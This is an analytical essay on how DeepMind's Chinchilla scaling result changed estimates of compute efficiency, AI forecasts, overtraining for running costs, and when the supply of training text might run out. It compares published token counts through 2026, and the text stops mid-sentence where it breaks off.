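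AI Impacts defines a hardware overhang in terms of running many copies of a model, and rebalancing did reduce the compute each copy needs. Generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so Gopher's training compute could generate 0.9 trillion tokens with Gopher or 3.6 trillion with Chinchilla. If the chips worked as efficiently as in training, Gopher's cluster could run about 27,000 copies of Gopher at ten tokens a second each, or 109,000 copies of Chinchilla. Both numbers are too high, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog doubts that small changes in this surplus affect anyone's decisions. With tens of thousands of copies possible either way, a factor of four probably makes little strategic difference.

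### Size

Overhangs worry people because they could produce a large and sudden jump without new hardware. This suggests testing whether a gain is large compared with ordinary progress, whether it reaches working models quickly, whether developers already have every other input they need, and whether it can happen repeatedly. A repeatable gain matters more than a one-time gain because counting chips would mislead forecasters each time.

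The estimates of the gain for Gopher ranged from twofold to fourfold. One can judge whether that is large by how long other trends take to deliver the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* estimates, with great uncertainty, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year.

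| Trend | Yearly factor | Time to match a gain of 2 | Time to match a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Better methods | 3 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 21 months | 42 months |

For a developer whose compute was growing at the usual rate, rebalancing was worth five to twelve months. A university group with a fixed budget would have had to wait much longer for cheaper chips to give it the same improvement, so the gain was larger for people who could not simply spend more. (The chip figures come from the years after Chinchilla and only illustrate the point.)

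The gain from rebalancing would also have grown as developers scaled up if nobody had found the error. If a developer had followed the 2020 advice and trained Gopher's successor with ten times the compute, which is about 17 months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate, the model would have had about 1.5 trillion parameters and used 540 billion tokens. By Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected loss formula, a well-balanced model could have matched it with 3.6 times less compute. If the developer had kept to 300 billion tokens out of habit, a well-balanced model could have matched the result with 8 times less. Both figures extrapolate the formula to models with far fewer tokens per parameter than those it was fitted on, but it is clear enough that the gain grows with scale.

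### Speed

A better prompt can improve every copy of a model as soon as someone thinks of it, but rebalancing requires a new training run, which took weeks even for a laboratory that already had the training text.

Open models released after March 2022 suggest that developers took about a year to rebalance. In Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, BLOOM-176B (July 2022) has 2.2 tokens per parameter and GLM-130B (August 2022) has 3.1, barely above GPT-3's ratio. Their developers had probably chosen a model size before they could read the DeepMind paper. LLaMA-65B, which Meta trained with roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, followed in February 2023 with 22 tokens per parameter. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so outsiders waited eleven months for a similar model. Laboratories that keep their models private may have moved faster.

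Test scores jumped more abruptly. Chinchilla's MMLU score was well above the 2021 forecasts of 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who commissioned the forecasts, reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) that the forecasters had considered such a high score very unlikely.

Rebalancing explains only part of the surprise, because Gopher had already scored 60.0%. The forecasters expected progress of 6.3 points a year. At that rate, Gopher reached its score about a year early, and Chinchilla reached 67.6% nearly two years early. Rebalancing and DeepMind's other changes therefore account for about half of Chinchilla's lead over the forecast.

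The forecasts were also poor for reasons that had nothing to do with Chinchilla. The website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without this limit. Forecasters did even worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted a record of 12.7% for June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. That result, the largest surprise of the year, came from Minerva, which was made by fine-tuning an existing model on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

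By June 2023 the MMLU record had jumped again, to 86.4%, 23 points above the 2021 forecast. Steinhardt credits the record to GPT-4 and the improvement mainly to scaling up. Larger models usually train on more text too, as he notes, so some of the improvement may have come from a better balance between model size and data. But a forecaster who had known about rebalancing in 2021 and nothing else would still have predicted far too low a score for 2023.

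### Other inputs and repetition

Developers differed in whether they had the other inputs they needed. DeepMind had them all, OpenAI had about half the text it needed, and most outsiders would have had to collect and clean most of theirs. AI Impacts' definition assumes that owners of hardware can use it for the new systems as soon as the software exists, but very few owners could do that in 2022.

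Rebalancing also does badly on repetition. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrite the loss formula in terms of compute C and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M:

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η.

E is again the unavoidable loss, and a, b and η are constants. The formula is valid if the penalties for limited size and limited text shrink at the same rate. The bracket is smallest at the best ratio, and a developer who reaches that ratio can gain nothing more by changing M. The exponent on C is the same for every fixed ratio, so the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by as much as before. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this complaint about algorithmic refinements generally, that they lower the constant in front but leave the relation between resources and quality just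 as steep.

Rebalancing could produce a similar gain again only if the current rule is wrong. That is possible, since Videau and colleagues estimate that the two competing loss formulas differ a hundredfold on the best ratio of data to parameters at today's largest compute budgets. Under the corrected 2022 formula, a model whose ratio is off by a factor of ten uses about 1.6 times the compute it needs, and one whose ratio is off by a factor of a hundred uses five to six times what it needs, a greater waste than Gopher's. A developer with good measurements at large scale would be unlikely to make an error of that size, but in 2020 the error that DeepMind later found might also have seemed unlikely.

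Other kinds of improvement can follow, but they may be hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, and that some might even do harm there. Researchers could therefore pass over a valuable method until they have enough compute to test it on large models. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, progress since 2012 consists of long stretches of minor refinement broken by rare, large transitions, with the switch to transformers accounting for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These past transitions don't tell us when to expect the next one.

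### Whether the word still means anything

If an overhang exists whenever a better method gets more out of existing chips, there has always been one. At a rate of threefold a year, methods improved roughly 7.5-fold in the 22 months between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Rebalancing was worth a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3 by the corrected formula, which is less than a quarter of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. With the constants printed in 2022, the share would be about half. The other advances together did more to raise what GPT-3's compute could achieve, yet nobody says that each of them revealed an overhang.

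*Taboo "compute overhang"* takes this objection to its limit. With arbitrarily good methods, a developer could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the claim that enough hardware already exists is almost certainly true but does not help anyone make a forecast or a decision.

A commenter replied that it is still useful to ask whether developers are one or a few "easy-to-find" insights away from human-level AI on much less compute than today's largest runs use. The commenter admitted that the question is fuzzy, because even someone who knew every possible design would not know how long researchers would take to find the good ones.

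This reply keeps the word "overhang" usable but makes it partly a claim about researchers. An overhang in this sense needs a missing idea that is within reach, and a gain much larger than ordinary progress would bring while people look for it. Rebalancing was well within reach, since two training runs using less than 1% of GPT-3's compute were enough to expose the error. But the gain was not large enough to qualify, because methods in general improved several-fold in the two years that the error lasted, and leading developers' compute grew about 19-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

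It is therefore reasonable to say there was a small overhang in training efficiency, provided one states its size as a factor. Without that figure, "overhang" suggests a larger gain than the evidence supports.

### The dispute over forecasts

Readers of the DeepMind paper disagreed about whether it should make them expect powerful AI sooner. Nardo argued that it should, mainly for two reasons. First, developers could improve their models immediately, without more compute or a new invention. Second, they could expect further inventions, because the 2022 law implied that language models were weak in an area where improvement is known to be possible.

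This argument compares models with people. Nardo assumes that a person takes in at most 100,000 words a day, or 3.65 billion tokens over 50 years at two tokens per word. Chinchilla was trained on nearly 400 times as many. (The total printed in Nardo's report is much lower than 3.65 billion, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Under the 2020 law, models mainly needed more parameters. The human brain has far more parameters than any model did, so it gave no reason to hope that models could manage with fewer. Under the 2022 law, models needed more text, and the brain shows that a learner can manage with much less.

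Nardo explained the argument with a marathon analogy. A friend reaches the halfway point in an hour and a half, and you then learn that her shoelaces have been untied the whole way. You should now expect her to finish sooner than you previously thought, because her time so far is more impressive than it looked and she may well stop to tie her laces.

Several people objected. The commenter Paradiddle replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knows how to produce the insights that would let models learn from less text, and that research programmes can stall for long periods. Felix Hofstätter thought the finding might even delay progress, because a field that depends on new ideas is less predictable than one that depends on a growing supply of chips. Matt Goldenberg observed that the discovery is evidence that large gains exist, but also leaves one fewer to find. Which of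 these two considerations matters more depends on what one believed before the discovery.

The analogy suits rebalancing, because once DeepMind had published the ratio, any developer with enough text knew how to rebalance. It suits the hoped-for improvement in data efficiency much less well, and Paradiddle's objection seems right there. Nardo was cautious about both arguments, ranking the immediate improvement fifth and the argument from data efficiency last when ordering the report's eight implications by confidence. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, made the same comparison with the brain but drew the opposite conclusion, that language models of the current design use data far too inefficiently to reach human-level AI.

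The 2022 formula also predicts a higher loss for very large models. For 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, it gives 1.75 as printed, while the 2020 formula gives 1.15. But the 2020 formula has no term for unavoidable loss, so its predictions fall to zero as models grow, which cannot be right for text that is partly unpredictable. Nardo therefore declined to treat the difference as a reason for later forecasts. The two studies also used different text and tokenizers, so their losses are not quite comparable.

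Another argument for delay came from "biological anchors", a method that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in 2020 to estimate, partly from the size of the brain, how much compute powerful AI would need. The estimate assumed that training data would grow as model size to the power 0.8. A commenter in the forum discussion *Link training compute optimal large language models* noted that the DeepMind result raises this power to about 1. A model 100,000 times larger than those of 2022 would then need ten times more compute than the method had assumed, which would delay the forecast by perhaps a few years.

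Another commenter replied that the finding also lowers the compute needed for any given level of performance, and guessed that the net effect was to bring the forecast forward. The two commenters make different assumptions about what powerful AI needs. Under the new law, training it takes more compute if it needs a particular number of parameters, but less if it needs a particular level of performance. Chinchilla supports the second assumption, because it beat a model four times its size.

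Later events partly support each side. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models cost much more to run. So there was another large gain, as Nardo expected, but it came two and a half years after Chinchilla, and from teaching models to use more computation on each answer rather than to learn more from each token of text.

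### How developers used the gain

Developers who accepted the 2022 result could have trained the strongest model their compute allowed. Many instead trained smaller models on more data than the result recommended, giving up some quality for lower running costs. Hoffmann and colleagues had already said that Chinchilla's smaller size made it cheaper to use.

A developer pays for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it. If users put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is roughly

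6 × N × D + 2 × N × T.

Both terms grow with N, but only the training term grows with D. The more people use a model, the more worthwhile it is to make N smaller and make up for the lost quality with more text. The next table shows three models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla under the corrected loss formula.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Running compute per token (FLOP) |
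|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.35 × 10¹¹ |

Halving the model's size raises training compute by 30% and halves the compute used for each token afterwards. The smaller model uses less compute in total once users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it, which would take a little over eight months for a service that handles 10 billion tokens a day. Halving the model again takes four times as much training compute and reduces the total only after another 66 trillion tokens. According to the formula, no amount of text would let a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters match the original. These estimates leave out the memory a smaller model saves, and they assume that the extra training text is as good as the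 original text.

Overtraining is less risky if developers can predict how the model will turn out. Gadre and colleagues tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. From small runs, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio. Training that model took 300 times more compute than the small runs. Developers can therefore plan an overtrained model much as they would a balanced one, at least at these modest sizes.

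LLaMA-65B was close to the 2022 rule, but Meta soon departed from it. The ratios of training tokens to parameters below come from Epoch AI. Some of the newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table also gives the ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

| Model | Developer | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
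|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | February 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 2-7B | Meta | July 2023 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |
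| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG | July 2025 | 438 | 438 |

Meta trained the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the smaller one had ten times as many tokens per parameter. Its largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained at a ratio within a factor of two of the one Chinchilla recommended. So developers still used most of the gain to improve quality in their largest models, while in smaller models they used it to lower running costs.

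Llama 3-70B shows how much extra training compute a developer may spend to get a smaller model. By the corrected formula, it used 1.7 times as much compute as a model with about 186 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would have needed to reach the same loss. PaLM, one of the undertrained models of 2022, was inefficient by the same factor. But Google's mistake left it with a model that was expensive to run, while Meta got one with well under half the parameters of the balanced alternative.

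Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the ratio recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla rule. This probably overstates how far developers have moved towards overtraining, because the rule comes from dense models, in which all parameters are active. Kimi K2 has 24 times the rule's ratio if one counts only active parameters, but slightly less than the rule's ratio if one counts all of them.

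## The 2022 argument that text would run out before money

Rebalancing and overtraining both use text faster than the 2020 advice did. Under the DeepMind rule, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Developers can buy more chips, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Once a developer has collected all the usable text, extra compute can only go into a larger model, and each further increase in size lowers the loss by less. In 2022, several writers concluded that text might soon replace money as the main limit on language models.

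Whether text or money runs out first depends on how much usable text there is and how much developers can spend. Training Google's PaLM took 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $12 million, by the estimate that Nardo used. At that rough price, the billion-dollar training run that Andy Jones thought large companies could afford would buy about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute is to train a 1.3-trillion-parameter model on 26 trillion tokens. If developers could find less usable text than that, they would run out of text before money.

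### A count of the known text

The best-known case is in nostalgebraist's post of July 2022, *chinchilla's wild implications*, which begins with how much text PaLM should have had. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss formula has its minimum, as Hoffmann and colleagues derive, at

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

With the constants published in the 2022 Chinchilla paper and PaLM's compute, the optimal amount of training data is 0.744 × (4.21 × 10²³)^0.5484, or 6.7 trillion tokens. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion.

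To see whether so much text existed, nostalgebraist added up the collections that laboratories had described in their papers. Even a generous total came to 3.2 trillion tokens, less than half of what PaLM's compute seemed to require. DeepMind's collection, MassiveText, had 2.35 trillion by itself. Specialised text looked even scarcer, because nostalgebraist thought developers had used nearly all the public code, books and scientific papers posted on arXiv. The PaLM team had also noted that some of their sources began to repeat after 780 billion tokens, which is where they ended training.

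That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because how soon a source repeats depends on how heavily developers sample it. Google may have used all of a few favourite sources while leaving other text unused, as DeepMind did when it repeated Wikipedia for Chinchilla but used only about an eighth of its code data.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarise nostalgebraist as concluding that the available text could support a compute-optimal model at most 1.6 times as large as Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.2 trillion tokens would support a model 2.3 times as large. By either figure, text would run out long before a developer had spent a billion dollars.

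### Nardo's dates

In September 2022, Nardo used the count to estimate when training text would run out. If the amount of training text kept growing 2.3-fold a year, models would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025. If developers adopted the DeepMind rule and compute kept growing at its existing rate, they would get there in December 2023. All further growth in compute would then go into parameters, so parameter counts would grow faster during 2024 than if nobody had discovered that models were too large.

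The dates are for a typical model, because Nardo's trend covers models of very different sizes. The trend gives about 250 billion tokens for the spring of 2022, but by then PaLM had already used three times as many and Chinchilla more than five times as many. A developer who started from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and multiplied that by 2.8 each year, the rate in Nardo's faster projection, would have reached the limit in January 2023. However, Nardo used the constants printed in 2022, and the same method with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants gives June 2024 instead of December 2023.

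Nardo inferred that owners of private text, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, would gain an advantage over OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI once the public supply ran out. Governments willing to seize their citizens' data would also benefit, which favoured China over the European Union. When a commenter questioned placing Google and DeepMind on opposite sides, Nardo replied that it might be illegal for Google to share private data with DeepMind. Nardo also saw a possible benefit for AI governance, because only about a dozen organisations had private text on this scale and a small group may find it easier to coordinate.

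A shortage of text would affect some subjects more than others. A computer can generate unlimited elementary mathematics problems, but not facts about biology, so Nardo expected faster progress on the mathematics questions in MMLU than on the biology ones. By the same reasoning, models might master research on making AI more capable before research on making it safe, because the first field has a much larger literature.

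### How much text PaLM's compute called for

The requirement of 6.7 trillion tokens comes from the faulty 2022 fit. With the corrected constants, the same equation gives 8.36 × (4.21 × 10²³)^0.4874, or 2.7 trillion tokens. The next table adds the rule of thumb and the DeepMind paper's other two estimates, interpolated from its projections.

| Estimate | Best N for PaLM's compute | Best D for PaLM's compute |
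|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula, printed constants | 63 billion | 6.7 trillion |
| Fitted formula, corrected constants | 154 billion | 2.7 trillion |
| Lower envelope | 141 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| Fixed compute | 130 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion |

The printed formula gives a result far from the other estimates. Two of the three methods in the DeepMind paper gave a requirement of about 3 trillion tokens, so a reader in July 2022 could have reached that figure without the correction. Nostalgebraist counted just about enough text to train a compute-optimal model with PaLM's compute.

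The choice of estimate matters even more for the largest training run that 3.2 trillion tokens can support. The printed formula gives a limit of 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, barely more than Chinchilla used, which would mean that text had in effect already run out. The corrected formula gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the rule of 20 gives 3.1 × 10²⁴, both about five times higher and somewhat more than PaLM used. The gap between the estimates grows with scale. For a trillion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues project 21 trillion tokens from the lower envelope, 27 trillion from the fixed-compute curves and 94 trillion from the formula.

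Having less than the ideal amount of text also raises the loss less than the gap between 3.2 and 6.7 trillion tokens suggests, because the loss curve is almost flat near the best split between parameters and tokens. According to the printed formula, if Google had used PaLM's compute to train a model with 132 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens, it would have achieved 88% of the improvement over PaLM that was possible with the same compute and unlimited text.

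### What more compute can buy once text runs out

The claim that money stops buying improvement is true only in the long run. Suppose a developer has 3.2 trillion tokens and trains on each one once. The best-balanced training run takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the corrected formula, and beyond that point the developer can only add parameters. The table compares the compute this developer needs with the compute needed by a developer who has unlimited text, both in multiples of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

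| Compute needed with unlimited text | Compute needed with 3.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 30 | about 530 |
| 56 or more | out of reach |

The first tenfold improvement takes about twice as much compute as it would with unlimited text. After that, the extra compute needed rises steeply, and even an infinitely large model would only match what 56 times the compute could achieve with unlimited text. The real penalties are probably worse, because the formula seems too optimistic about models with so little text per parameter. The model in the second row, for example, has 3.9 trillion parameters and 0.8 tokens for each. Still, a developer who ran out of text at PaLM's scale could have kept improving models for some time by spending more.

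### What the count left out

A more serious weakness is that nostalgebraist counted collections described in papers. That total shows how much text laboratories had gathered by 2022, under standard advice that called for about 300 billion tokens, so few of them had a reason to collect ten times that amount. A developer who needed more could, like OpenAI with GPT-3, have filtered web pages less strictly or collected more of them. It was unclear how much of the remaining text was worth training on. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was high-quality.

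The scaling law also doesn't cover reused text. In the runs behind it, every model saw less than one epoch of data, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated passes to future work. Meta's Galactica models, trained largely on scientific text, were one prominent exception in 2022. They went through their data 4.25 times, and their loss on unseen text kept falling throughout. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that nobody had compared Galactica with a similar model trained once on fresh text, so it was hard to tell how repeated text compared with new text. In their own experiments, they found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text.

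Repeating text helps considerably because the compute that a collection can support grows as the square of the number of tokens. Four passes through 3.2 trillion tokens make 12.8 trillion, enough for a run with sixteen times as much compute as a single pass supports. At PaLM's price, that run would cost about $230 million, well short of a billion.

### Replies at the time

Some readers of nostalgebraist's post expected developers to find new text. One commenter thought the problem was about as hard as scaling up transformers had been, and that companies with almost unlimited money would engineer a solution. Readers' suggestions included transcribing the speech in YouTube videos, training on images as well as text, and removing passages that interfere with learning.

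Another proposal was to train on text written by models. In a comment on Nardo's report, ESRogs predicted that developers would get around the limit this way, provided they checked the text first. ESRogs compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The comparison works best where checking is easy. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a computer can verify a calculation, but there is no similar test for a good essay or a sound historical argument.

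Machine-written text could also make the shortage worse. Readers of a later forecast worried that language models would fill the web with mediocre writing, which developers would then collect for training. One reader recalled a similar problem in machine translation, when website owners posted pages translated by Google and software looking for human translations picked them up. Others replied that developers could filter out generated text or use only older pages.

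Developers could also pay for text. Nardo pointed out that the usual calculation treats text as free, and proposed adding its price, so that a developer chooses N and D to get the lowest loss when

cost of compute + cost of text = budget.

A fixed limit of 3.2 trillion tokens is an extreme case, in which text is free up to that point and unavailable at any price beyond it. More realistically, the price rises as developers use up the easy sources, and they respond by training somewhat larger models on somewhat less text than would be compute-optimal. They then have to divide the same budget between text and chips, and there is no sharp point at which text replaces money as the limit.

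Paying people to write, however, can make sense for small amounts of specialised text but not for the bulk of a training set. In a 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues consider hiring ten million people to write 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. They would produce 70 trillion words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, or roughly half a cent a word. That is a few hundred times what Google paid per token for the compute to train PaLM.

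### Estimating the stock of human text

The argument depended on an estimate of how much text existed, including text that no laboratory had yet collected. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, published one in late 2022 and compared it with the likely growth of training sets.

They projected the demand for text in two ways. One projection continued the historical trend. Language datasets had been doubling in size about every 16 months, and the largest had reached 2 trillion words. The other started from a forecast of the compute available for the largest training run and assumed that the best amount of text grows as the square root of compute.

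The researchers first estimated the total supply of text, whatever its quality. One model multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by a constant amount of text per user. Others used the size of Common Crawl, the number of indexed websites, the output of popular platforms and even recorded speech. Together these gave a 90% range from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion words, a factor of about a thousand. They thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about a quadrillion. To reach 10 quadrillion, humanity would have to record its text messages, phone calls and video meetings for years.

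They separately estimated the amount of high-quality text, meaning text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or readers' votes for a web page. They added up digitised books, public code and scientific papers, then assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in existing ones. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 0.8 words per token, that is about 11 trillion tokens, more than three times nostalgebraist's total.

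*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the same work and gives the dates at which datasets would match the size of each stock. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Stock of text | Date if datasets follow the historical trend | Date if datasets follow available compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
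| Low-quality | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

The early dates for running out of high-quality text depend on the assumption that books, code and papers must make up at least 30% of a training set. Under that assumption, their supply limits how much web text a developer can use, however much good web text there is. Nobody had shown that models need such a mixture.

The researchers did not expect progress to end when text ran out, even though they projected that high-quality text would be exhausted by 2026. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the projections left out better methods for learning from limited text. They thought such methods would be fairly easy to find, since developers had never been short of unlabelled text and had hardly looked for them. They polled colleagues at Epoch AI, whose combined estimate was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly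 slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### The 2024 revision

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is larger than the earlier estimate of high-quality text for two main reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, so a fixed share of books and papers was no longer needed, and dropping that requirement raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied it by another two to five.

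The stock is about 30 times larger than the earlier figure for high-quality text, but demand grows so quickly that the median year for using it up moved only from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The larger stock has a much bigger effect on how much training compute the text can support. The table shows the biggest training run each estimate supports at 20 tokens per parameter, and what it would cost at PaLM's price.

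| Estimate of available text | Tokens | Compute supported (FLOP) | Cost at PaLM's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, July 2022 | 3.2 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | $15 million |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022, high-quality text | 11 trillion | about 4 × 10²⁵ | about $180 million |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | about $130 billion |

By either 2022 estimate, a developer with a billion dollars would have run out of text before money. By the 2024 estimate, the money would have run out first, because even the low end of the range is almost four times the 26 trillion tokens that a billion-dollar training run would have used. If chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the cost of training on all the text in the 2024 estimate would fall to about $12 billion by 2028.

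The 2022 argument was therefore wrong mainly because it underestimated the supply of text. With the corrected loss formula, 3.2 trillion tokens could support about five times as much compute, while the new estimate of the stock of text raised the supportable compute almost ten-thousandfold. Limited text would still limit progress, but at a much larger scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer who had used all 300 trillion tokens could build larger models to get gains equivalent to up to about a hundred times more compute, after which progress would level off.

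Overtraining would exhaust the stock sooner. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the DeepMind rule recommends, the median date moves to 2027. If they use a hundred times as many, it moves to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues think that overtraining by up to a hundred times could be profitable, depending on how much more customers use a better model.

The revision is also relevant to Nardo's prediction that owners of private text would gain. In their full 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging services such as WhatsApp about the same. Adding both to the public web could bring the total to 3 quadrillion, but at the projected rate of growth this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that anyone could use all the private text, because it is split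 among rival companies, much of it is worse than ordinary web text, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

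## Whether the supply of text has limited training since 2022

In July 2022, nostalgebraist counted 3.2 trillion tokens of known text, and Nardo expected training sets to reach that size between December 2023 and May 2025. Training sets reached it within that period and continued to grow. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times the total nostalgebraist had counted.

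### Training sets since 2023

Companies that release a model's parameters often also publish the number of tokens they trained it on. The largest total in the table below is 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, for Alibaba's Qwen3. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites this figure from Alibaba's own report. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two V4 models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Xiaomi's total comes from *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and that of Upstage, a Korean company, from *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Arcee AI built with two partner companies. The other recent figures are from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The rows for 2023 and 2024 give the totals that Meta and DeepSeek published.

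| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Multiple of 3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 0.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | 2023 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 4.8 |
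| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 trillion | 8.4 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 6.2 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 17 trillion | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 10 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 2.6 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 3.9 |

These totals include repeated text and text written by models. Arcee AI drew Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, of which models wrote more than 8 trillion. If it sampled human and model-written text in proportion to their shares of the mix, Trinity Large trained on about 10 trillion tokens of human text. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's tokens, which leaves about 15 trillion tokens of human text. Both human-text totals are at least three times the 2022 count.

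Tokens also differ in length. Motif Technologies uses a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The text that the company counts as 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it tried.

The largest totals in the table stopped growing after 2025. They rose 26-fold in the little over two years between LLaMA-65B and Qwen3, but DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens, a year later, is slightly below Qwen3's total. At the 2.3-fold yearly rate in Nardo's study, the largest training set would have grown from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 18 trillion by April 2025, far below Qwen3's total, and to 48 trillion by June 2026, well above DeepSeek-V4's.

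A shortage of text would produce this levelling, but so would developers not disclosing their token totals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish totals for their leading models, and some open developers have stopped doing so. Alibaba has given no figure for its newer Qwen3.8, nor has MiniMax for M3.1-Flash. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models and found that only one disclosed its data mixture, token count and compute together. The table is therefore good evidence that 3.2 trillion was far too low, but it does little to show where growth has stopped.

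### The text needed for the largest runs

The largest published estimate of a model's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. This is nearly 200 times what PaLM used. For a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter, the best split is

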